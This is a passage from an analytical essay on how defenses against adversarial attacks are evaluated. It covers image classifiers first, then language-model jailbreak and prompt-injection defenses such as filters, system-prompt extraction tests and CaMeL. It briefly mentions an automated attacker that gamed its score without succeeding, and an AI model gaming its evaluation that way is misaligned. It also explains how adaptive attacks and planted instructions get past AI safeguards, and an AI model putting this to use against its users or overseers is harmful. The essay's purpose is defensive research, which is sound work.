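The guarantee also covers only ℓ2 distance. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by at most 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255, within the certified radius of 0.64. The standard ℓ∞ test allows 8/255. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows less than 0.5/255 per value. The certificate doesn't cover rotating the picture or sticking a patch on it unless the resulting change falls within the radius.

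In practice nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. The program classifies many noisy copies and estimates a lower limit on p_A from the counts, so each certificate is true only with high probability. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), who defend this line of research in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, acknowledge that such methods can wrongly certify a picture, and that sampling takes so much computation that researchers usually test on 1% of ImageNet's validation pictures. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

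A certificate can also be wrong because of a bug. If a program adds noise with σ = 0.25 but uses 0.5 in the formula, every radius it reports is twice as large as it should be, even though the theorem is true. Attacks therefore remain useful for testing certified models, because an adversarial example well inside a certified radius would probably mean an error in the code rather than in the mathematics.

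Each certificate covers one picture and guarantees only that small changes to it won't change the model's answer, which may still be wrong. Mangal and colleagues also report that certified defenses are not widely used. Critics find distance bounds too weak because real attackers needn't keep their changes small, and too strong because attackers rarely control every pixel. Mangal's team replies that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. That seems a fair defense of the certificates, as long as nobody claims that meeting this requirement is enough.

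Where certification works well, it can establish a model's robust accuracy almost exactly. The model that best withstood Croce and Hein's attacks on MNIST digits was trained with a method built for certification. Its designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the attacks showed that it was at most 93.96%. On CIFAR-10, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is much wider. The best of the certified classifiers that Tramèr considered in 2021 had a certified accuracy of 33% at 8/255, about half the accuracy that the best adversarially trained models of the time kept under attack.

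### What a ban on randomness would have discarded

A reviewer who concluded from the 2018 breaks that randomness doesn't work would have rejected randomized smoothing before anyone knew how good it was. By then, according to Cohen and colleagues, two groups had already proposed similar techniques, without any proof. Other researchers later proved guarantees for smoothing, and Cohen's team then improved those guarantees.

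Random resizing and randomized smoothing both use randomness, but in different ways. Random resizing only made the gradient noisy, and attackers could average out the noise. In smoothing, the noise determines the answer itself, and the proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the method. To tell the two kinds of defense apart, one has to ask why an attacker with full knowledge would fail.

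RobustBench exempts defenses with proofs from its entry rules. Its documentation, as reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists Cohen's paper as an example.

Still, a cruder rule of distrusting every randomized defense that lacked a proof would have been right most of the time. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested randomized defenses from three further papers, none of them certified. In all nine comparisons, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than ten points. One model still kept 45.56% robust accuracy, about the same as plain adversarial training. The lack of a proof was therefore a good reason to expect a randomized defense to be weaker than reported and to attack it before believing its figures, but not to stop all work on randomness.

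### Image classifiers since 2020

The best measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose by about 6.5 points a year from 2017 to late 2020, and by about 2.5 points a year from then until 2024. Mądry's 2017 model keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The top model in a late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard has 65.87%, and the best figure in Bunzel's July 2026 list is 75.28%, for a model from 2024.

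In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that the trend up to 2020 had pointed to something like 90% by the time of his talk, about four years later, but "we plateaued." The word is a little strong for a gain of about nine points, but he is right that progress fell short of the earlier trend. He suggested that the problem may be too hard, because the attacker can see the whole model and change any pixel.

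None of the 98 leaderboard models in Bunzel's list for this bound is newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first, but that model is also from 2024. The lack of newer models may partly mean that fewer people are submitting them, so it is weaker evidence that progress has stopped than a series of failed attempts would be.

The 75.28% record comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it blocks small variations around the typical value, which attackers are thought to exploit. This creates a flat region, like those that deprived attacks of a gradient in the rounding defenses. The gain may still be real, and AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients. But the best model without this step scores only about a point lower, so how far to trust the last point of the record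 depends on how well it holds up against attacks designed for this step.

That other model shows how expensive the remaining progress is. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained it on 300 million synthetic pictures and raised the record from 71% to 74%. They also trained many smaller models to see how the loss falls with scale, and fitted this formula:

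$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E′ remains however much computing is used. With perfect synthetic pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance this way would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

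They then showed people pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. In this small study, people's accuracy was also around 90%, because roughly one attacked picture in ten no longer looked like its original label, even though the 8/255 limit on changes was meant to prevent this. The best models, which are about 25 points short of a perfect score, are therefore only about 15 points behind people.

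Robust models are also still less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models at this bound were, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on such pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The most robust model gets about 6.4% of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. For anyone who expects few attacks, the main effect of using a robust model would be more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

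## Did requiring adaptive attacks improve the evidence?

Requiring adaptive attacks only partly improved the evidence. By 2020 most designers had moved from running existing attacks to writing attacks on their own defenses, but those attacks were usually too weak to expose the flaws. Testing with a standard set of attacks that designers can't weaken by accident corrected many published figures, though it still misses weaknesses that an attack designed for the specific defense can expose.

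### Writing the advice down

Carlini's (2018) first requirement in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* was that designers ask what attack could defeat their defense and then show that the attack fails. He called an evaluation that does everything else but skips this step "fundamentally flawed".

He explained why with a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Anyone can read the message by moving the letters back 13 places. Suppose the designer changes the 13 to 14 and shows that the old attack no longer works. The attacker only has to move the letters back 14 places. The designer could repeat this for every possible shift, each time defeating the previous attack without making the cipher any safer.

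Carlini also argued that stopping existing attacks was no longer an achievement. He estimated that more than half of over 200 defense papers had already done it. He said the most common comparison in the literature was between a new defense's results against a fixed set of attacks and an older defense's results against adaptive attacks. This comparison is unfair because 90% effectiveness on the first test and 10% on the second measure different things.

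He recommended running iterative attacks for at least 1,000 steps, because no sensible threat model has an attacker who can compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

In 2019 Carlini replaced this page with *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which he wrote with eight others. His coauthors included Nicolas Papernot, who had helped design defensive distillation, and Ian Goodfellow, who had helped design thermometer encoding. Carlini had helped break both defenses, so the new rules came from defenders as well as attackers.

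Carlini and colleagues warn that designers who have spent months on a defense easily take a failed attack as proof that the defense works, when the attack may have failed because of a mistake they could fix. They ask designers to "completely switch their frame of mind" at that point and try as hard as possible to show that the defense is ineffective. They also ask designers to release their code and trained models. In the study of ICLR 2018 defenses, the attackers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

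The paper includes a checklist of 25 main items, each chosen because it would have revealed the flaw in several evaluations that later failed. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly, and Carlini and his co-authors called the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defense could probably satisfy all of them, while Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses then known, did not satisfy them all. They also expected the common mistakes to change and planned to keep updating the list.

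A reviewer can easily verify some items, such as whether the designers tried 10,000 random changes to each picture or plotted the attack's success against the size of the change. The most important item, performing adaptive attacks, is the hardest to verify because a reviewer has to judge whether the attack was any good.

### More adaptive attacks, same failures

Designers did change how they tested their defenses. According to Carlini, earlier evaluations often showed only that existing attacks failed, whereas ten of the thirteen papers in the 2020 study included an adaptive attack. He called this a big improvement.

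All thirteen defenses failed, including the ten whose designers had attempted adaptive attacks. In that sample, knowing about such an attempt would not have helped a reader pick out a sound defense.

Many of the thirteen defenses made it hard for an attack to follow the gradient, the same flaw that had undone most of the ICLR 2018 defenses. Carlini's biggest worry was that the designers had known about this flaw and still failed to avoid it. They argued at length in their papers that it did not explain their results, and by his account they were wrong every time. He gave three main reasons for the continued failures.

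Attacking a defense well is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning and not in security. Designers often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defense, but that attack may not suit the new one.

Designers also gain nothing from a successful attack on their own work. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it is left with a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately running a bad test. But good attacks take time, and it is hard to find time for an attack that will probably make the paper unpublishable if it succeeds.

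Finally, there are too few expert reviewers. Suppose a conference receives 75 defense papers (in the range Carlini gives), and each has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of getting no reviewer who can judge the evaluation. On average, nearly four papers would get no such reviewer, so even a careful conference could accept a few unsound defenses each time. As late as 2024, a top security conference accepted Sabre, whose paper contained no adaptive attack.

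Reviewers' preference for sweeping claims makes this worse. In computer security, a designer may legitimately claim protection against a limited attacker, such as one who can't see the model. Carlini would rather see small advances of that kind done well.

Outside researchers also have little incentive to test individual defenses. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually don't regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break many at once. A defense that doesn't fit into such a collection may never face an independent attack.

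### When warning signs became a pass mark

Designers also misused the advice. Athalye's team had listed five warning signs of masked gradients, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, and had said that the list might miss some cases. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers in which designers claimed that a defense's robustness was real because it showed none of the signs.

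Popovic's team tested this reasoning on one of the eight, a defense called Parametric Noise Injection. It adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i \cdot \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here v_i is one of the original values and η is noise whose typical size, σ, matches the spread of the values in that layer. Adversarial training sets the multiplier α_i, and so the amount of noise. The defense's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

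The team adversarially trained networks on 100 categories of ImageNet, with and without noise added to the weights. Under PGD with a bound of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy and the network with noise kept 60.60%. When the team repeated the attack with the EOT method, averaging 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. The noise had made the network about six points less robust than adversarial training alone.

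The same reversal happened in all sixteen comparisons of this kind, which covered two network designs, two bounds and several ways of adding the noise. Results were less uniform for the one-step attack. Against it, the noisy networks of the second design still did slightly better than the plain one, even when the attacker averaged the gradients. Popovic and colleagues also relied on the designers' own report that the defense had passed the five checks.

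The noise can pass because most of the signs compare one attack with another, and it weakened the gradient attacks while leaving them in their normal order. PGD still reduced accuracy further than the one-step attack, to 60.60% compared with 71.24%. The signs catch attacks that fail badly, but here the attack was only about 16 points weaker than it should have been.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the test, but concede that this would not catch every case. Each new check on such a list is added after a defense has fooled someone, so a longer list provides little evidence about a defense that works in a new way.

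### A standard attack

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They instead blamed the weak tests on the lack of a reliable procedure that needed no tuning for each new defense. To provide one, they developed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and fixes all their settings in advance.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and a bad choice can make a model look much more robust than it is. The automatic version starts with steps twice as large as the bound and checks its progress at set points (steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best picture so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has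 not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then.

The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses the ordinary training loss, which a model can disable simply by having large logits. Suppose the logits for three categories are 10, 6 and 2, and the first category is correct. The model gives the correct answer a probability of about 98%. If every logit is 100 times larger, the model makes the same decisions, but the probability is so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. The other version therefore uses a ratio:

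$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct category's lead over its closest rival, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the value is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. With the larger logits, it is −(1000 − 600)/(1000 − 200) = −0.5 again. The model is wrong once the value rises above zero. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula to target nine wrong categories in turn.

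The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture, using only the model's scores and no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. For the other model, it was 0.03 points higher, but the designers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computing than AutoAttack. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One model for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

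For 36 of the 49 models, the reported figure was within ten points of the one AutoAttack found. This is less gloomy than the result of the group studies, in which attackers at least partly broke 30 of 32 defenses. Part of the difference is that many of the 49 models used variations on adversarial training, while the group studies mostly examined other methods. The sample also left out teams that didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code, and their claims may have been more overstated. AutoAttack does not adapt to the defense, so the other 13 models are the minimum number with seriously overstated results.

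One of the 49 shows how much AutoAttack can miss. An adversarially trained network with k-Winners-Take-All, the layer that makes the output jump around, had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. The two versions of PGD reduced this to 39.99% and 32.34%, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four together reduced it to 18.50%, so using different attacks clearly helped. But Tramèr's team studied how the layer disrupted the gradient, and their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the same defense to 0.16%.

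Because AutoAttack's settings are fixed, designers can't accidentally weaken it by choosing a bad step size or too few steps. But they can run it on each draft of a defense and keep the draft that scores best. This needn't be dishonest, since anyone who uses AutoAttack to guide development will tend to keep changes that interfere with it. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense, for example, did well under AutoAttack before an adaptive attack broke it. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and never claimed it was the strongest possible attack.

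RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reduces this problem through its entry rules and by accepting adaptive attacks on the models it lists. People who break a single defense can also record the result there, which journals and conferences seldom allow. Its figures are more trustworthy than those in a typical defense paper, but a high score still doesn't show how the model would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

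### Can an AI agent do the attacking?

Tramèr's team concluded in 2020 that no one could automate adaptive attacks. If that changed, reviewers could test a defense without finding an expert. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well language models can carry out these attacks as agents that write, run and revise code without a person's help.

To collect defenses, the team started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to one preprint server over ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 possible defense papers, and the team picked out 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours' work on each, the team had only 46 running. The rest failed mostly because their code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The 46 papers provided 51 working defenses, and the team added 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches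 people to evaluate robustness.

For each defense, the agent gets the code, the bound on changes and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures. A program can check that the changes are within the bound and count how many pictures the model still gets right. The attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half of what it was on the unaltered pictures.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The team then built an agent that works through four stages, much as a human attacker would: run the defense, make it possible to calculate a gradient, try a one-step attack, and extend this to an iterative attack. On the real defenses, the agent did best with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 running in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, made the one-step attack work on 13, and made the iterative attack work on 11, or about 21%.

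With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses (75%), but only six or nine of the 51 real ones (the paper gives both counts). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 13 of the 24 simplified defenses. Testing only on the simplified defenses would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for attacking real defenses.

The agents did worst at adapting their attacks to the defense. When a defense produced a gradient that pointed in a useless direction, they never found the right remedy. In one case, an agent replaced a troublesome operation with a made-up gradient that added up the image's pixel values. This let the next stage run but gave it no information about how to fool the model. Giving the agents the published paper that had broken a defense did not help much.

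The 21% doesn't measure the share of defenses that are unsound, because an attack can count as a success without disproving anything the designers claimed. Mądry's model, for example, is 87.14% accurate on unaltered pictures and keeps 44.04% under AutoAttack, just over half that figure. A slightly better attack would count as a success even if the designers had claimed only 40%. The team also warns that it may have run some defenses with poor settings or in simplified form, so a success doesn't definitively show that a defense is broken. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because the agents often couldn't get the defense running.

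These results are from March 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming, so today's agents may do considerably better. Even an unreliable agent could help reviewers, because anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered pictures through the model. The most expensive model in the tests cost $3.74 per defense, so a conference could run the agent on 75 submissions for about $280. But submissions would have to include code that still runs. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have.

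## Have defenses for language models repeated the pattern?

Defenses for language models have largely repeated the pattern. Their designers reported that almost no attacks succeeded, and outsiders who adapted their attacks then got through most of the time. The defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for causing harm. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the wishes of the person using it. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools to send emails, move money or delete files.

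### Twelve defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve language-model defenses of four kinds. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Florian Tramèr, who had led the 2020 study of thirteen image defenses. For each defense, they picked an existing attack method that they expected to work, adapted it and gave it plenty of computing time.

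The table gives attack success rates. For the filters and MELON, the protected model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Kind of defense | How it should work | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text in the prompt points the model back to its proper task | Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching: as low as 1% | Spotlighting and sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign: 2% | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
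| Filtering | A separate model flags suspicious text | PIGuard: 0%; the other three: 15% to 28% | PromptGuard: 94%; Protect AI and Model Armor: 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check shows whether the input has changed what the model does | MELON: 0%; Data Sentinel: missed almost no attacks | MELON: 89%; Data Sentinel: the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

The rows can't be used to rank the defenses, because the team kept each defense's own benchmark where it could. The team also chose the twelve to cover a range of techniques, so twelve failures out of twelve isn't a general failure rate, and neither was thirteen out of thirteen in 2020.

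The comparison with an unprotected model is more informative than the table. Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that may contain injections. Without any defense, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded every time. With spotlighting, the success rates were 28% and 99%, so the defense did almost nothing against either attack.

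The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how badly a fixed test can mislead. The fixed attack never succeeded against the model, even with no defense, so a useless defense would also have scored perfectly. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. Spotlighting lowered that rate to 47% and PIGuard lowered it to 49%, but with Protect AI's filter it was 81%. The lower rates may reflect real partial protection, but the team ran the search only once on each scenario, found that results varied a lot between runs, and expected a larger search budget to raise the success rates.

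PIGuard held up best among the filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary office tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

The three training defenses failed for a reason familiar from image classifiers. Unlike Mądry's adversarial training, they used fixed or weak attacks during training, and Nasr and colleagues found that the resulting protection did not carry over to new attacks.

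The team also held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to inject instructions into AgentDojo agents. The contestants and the automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants together succeeded in all 29. This comparison favors the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it, while the search had a single run of up to 800 attempts. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed, and against MELON at most 2.4% succeeded, whichever model it protected.

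### Why fixed tests came back

Nasr's team argue that testing of language-model defenses had become "strictly worse" than testing of image defenses a decade earlier. Many designers tested their defenses only against attack prompts that had worked on some earlier model. Others ran a published optimization attack without adapting it to their defense, often with little computing time.

The main cause, in their account, is that language models have no equivalent of PGD. Words can't be changed in small steps as pixel values can, and replacing one can change a model's answer unpredictably. One well-known gradient attack on text takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attacks of this kind are slow, need a lot of tuning and often do worse than a skilled person. With images, a program that needed little computation could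 beat any human attacker, so a designer who wanted a serious test could run one. Designers of language model defenses had no such program, and the easy option was to reuse old prompts. It is also harder to define a harmful answer than a wrong label.

The charge is a little too strong. Designers of image defenses also relied on old attacks at first, for example when testing defensive distillation. Data Sentinel's designers did try adaptive attacks, but these were too weak, which was also the usual problem the 2020 study found in tests of image defenses. The charge is fairest about what language-model researchers could have known, because by 2025 the image field had published its mistakes in detail.

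Nasr's team think that testing should now be more like ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks for a particular system. They ask designers to try to break their own defenses by hand and to make them easy for others to test. They also warn against using their automated attacks as the new standard a defense must pass. In one experiment the attacking program learned to raise its score without succeeding, so the team checked apparent successes by hand.

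### Two adaptive tests from 2026

Deep, Emmons and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) that only one kind of defense withstood attack. They put three secrets in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer that users don't see. An automated attacker, playing the user, then tried to extract the secrets, sending ten messages per round and learning from the replies.

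The length of the test mattered a great deal. After 25 rounds, none of the defenses had given way completely. One of them, which placed security rules at both ends of the prompt, had leaked a fragment in one attack out of 250. At round 277 it gave up nearly everything. The other defenses that Deep's team tested singly failed after 39 to 247 rounds, except for one that checked the model's replies. In that defense, ordinary program code blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. It leaked nothing, alone or combined with the others, in six runs of 5,000 attacks. (The paper gives the total as 15,000, which would fit three runs.)

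The design of the test partly explains that zero. The filter blocks replies that repeat the system prompt word for word, and the scoring program counts a leak only when a reply repeats the prompt's secrets, its name for the bot or a run of its words. Both programs miss reworded or encoded leaks, as Deep's team acknowledge. The attacker also used the score to choose its next messages, so it was not steered toward such leaks. The result supports the narrower claim that code can reliably stop a model from printing a known string.

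Their conclusion that every defense relying on the model broke is also too strong. A combination of all the defenses except the reply filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks but never revealed a whole secret. Most of the team work at Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems, and the paper recommends those tools. The main tests used one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, and each attack was a single message.

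The team also attacked three models with no added defense. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked everything within ten rounds, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have taken longer partly because it was a weaker attacker.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defenses for agents that browse the web. They built 360 pages with misleading pop-ups and measured how often an agent completed the attacker's goal, such as downloading a file. Across 21 pairings of a defense with one of two types of agent, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time.

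The headline suggests that adaptation broke the defenses, but most of them had nothing to break. The fixed pages already succeeded against 89% of runs with no defense for one type of agent, and 92% for the other. With defenses in place, the averages were still about 81% and 78%. Adaptation made a large difference in only four pairings:

| Defense | Type of agent | Fixed pages | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
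| SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots | Reads screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Reads screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | Reads screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of caution | Reads screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

These four cases repeat the pattern from image classifiers. The others show only that a defense tuned to one style of attack may not work against another. Several of the same defenses had cut attack success to nearly zero on an older set of pages whose malicious instructions were in plain view. In most of the other pairings, the rates rose by only a few points. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the adaptive search against an undefended agent, so these small rises may only mean that the search improved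 the pages in general.

The agent ran on an open model with about eight billion weights, far smaller than leading commercial models, and the search had at most ten rounds per page. The team also replaced DeAction's original checking model with this small one, which may have weakened the defense. So the study is good evidence about how these defenses work on a small agent, but weaker evidence about commercial products.

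Zhang's team then retrained one detector on their own attack pages, and successful attacks fell from about 90% to zero. The starting figures match those for the fixed pages, so the team seems to have tested the retrained detector only on fixed pages. It also raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups.

### Protection by design

Every defense so far, apart from the reply filter, depends on a model to recognize or resist an attack. An alternative is to assume that the model will be fooled and limit what it can then do. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a report and email the summary to Maria.

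1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the report, has it summarized and sends the result to Maria.
2. A second model reads the report and writes the summary. It cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, fixed rules check the labels and allow or refuse the action.

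If the report contains a planted order to send the company's accounts to a stranger, the second model may follow it, but it can only write a bad summary. The planning model never receives the order, so the program doesn't change. However, if the user asks the agent to send the summary to whichever contact the report names, planted text could supply the stranger's address without changing the program. The rules in the last step are meant to catch this.

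Like the proof behind randomized smoothing, this argument doesn't depend on how well the models resist manipulation, so a cleverer injection doesn't refute it. Nasr's team therefore left CaMeL and similar systems out of their study, since in most of their scenarios the agent fixed its plan before reading anything the attacker controlled, and the attack was certain to fail. Five of CaMeL's ten designers, including Carlini and Tramèr, were on that team, so they had a stake in CaMeL, but their reason is sound. They add that such designs suit only some tasks, and suggest testing them on tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads.

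Like a certificate, the guarantee also has limits. Planted text can still decide which branch the program takes, if the program already contains a choice, and it can make the summary false. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded false summaries, though these may matter a good deal to someone who acts on them.

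Errors in the software can break the guarantee too. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways information can leak indirectly. Other researchers found that the software sometimes labels a value as trusted even though it depends on untrusted data. CaMeL's plans are written in Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to that language's flexibility, which makes it hard to prove where information can flow.

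#### When agents call other agents

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), including Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, found that when one agent delegates work to others, the system as a whole can lose CaMeL's guarantee even though each agent keeps its own. An agent that fetches a document treats it as untrusted data. But if it then puts some of that text into a request to a second agent, the second agent treats the whole request as an instruction from its user, and its planning model reads it.

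They also proved that this problem affects every such system that has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data. If the agent with the tool has a helper, some user request will make the agent fetch the data and pass it to the helper. If the agent has only a supervisor, the supervisor can get the data from the agent and call it again with the data in the new request. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to carry out such requests, which seems a mild assumption for agents people would want to use.

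Their experiment shows how little a fixed test can reveal about a gap like this. They averaged the results of five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| A repaired version, which sends untrusted data through a separate channel | 0.0% |

A designer who saw only the 0.2% would have thought the second arrangement almost perfect, but the proof shows that it has no guarantee. Every attack that got through used the gap. The repaired version's 0.0% was measured on the same fixed attacks, so the reason to trust that version is the argument about its design. That argument depends on correct labels, and Peters-Gill and colleagues say their software inherits CaMeL's labelling flaw.

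#### What the guarantee costs

Agents protected by design complete fewer tasks, just as certified image classifiers lose accuracy. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an unprotected agent. On a benchmark of industrial tasks that Peters-Gill's team used, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The team's repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

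CaMeL's main difficulty is that it fixes its plan in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require an agent to change its plan based on what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and report that CaMeL and other defenses that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on them. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defense, reports that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. Hao Li led both projects, so he had an interest in tasks that suit a more flexible defense. But the weakness follows from CaMeL's design, and Peters-Gill's team also found that most failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan too early.

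Some systems avoid this by letting a model revise the rules as it works, which weakens the argument for trusting those systems. Progent checks each use of a tool against a set of rules, but a language model writes the rules and can update them after reading untrusted material. Narisetty's team, at the security company LaunchSafe Research, aimed an adaptive attack at that model. In tests with a small open model, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

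An attack tailored to a defense should not do worse than a standard attack. The low figure therefore suggests a weak attack at least as much as a strong defense, as Narisetty and colleagues say. They call the result preliminary, and their company builds products on this kind of protection. They also point out that designers of system-level defenses have mostly tested them against fixed attacks. This limitation matters much more for Progent than for CaMeL, because CaMeL's tests mainly check whether the software does what the argument requires.

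### The attacker's budget

Nasr's team assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption, but only if it would take more than any technology can supply. By that standard, a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors is not secure.

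Defenders can object that few real attackers resemble this one. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn whether it worked, and a service can suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious messages. Filters also stop people who copy old attacks from the internet. Nasr's team concede this and call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defense.

The measured numbers of attempts contradict part of the objection. In the scenarios where the automated search succeeded, it needed a median of 14 attempts against spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 against PIGuard. The highest median for any pairing of model and defense was 110. Attackers can also practice on a different agent. Zhang's team tuned pages against one agent and then tried them unchanged on two others, where the pages succeeded 84% to 95% of the time on average.

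Budgets do matter for some systems, though. Narisetty's team cite figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, under adaptive injection attacks on coding agents. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

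With p = 4.7%, this gives a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured figure at a hundred is much lower, so some test cases must be far harder to break than others. The model offers real protection against an attacker who can make only a few attempts, but these figures are not very reassuring if the attacker is determined.
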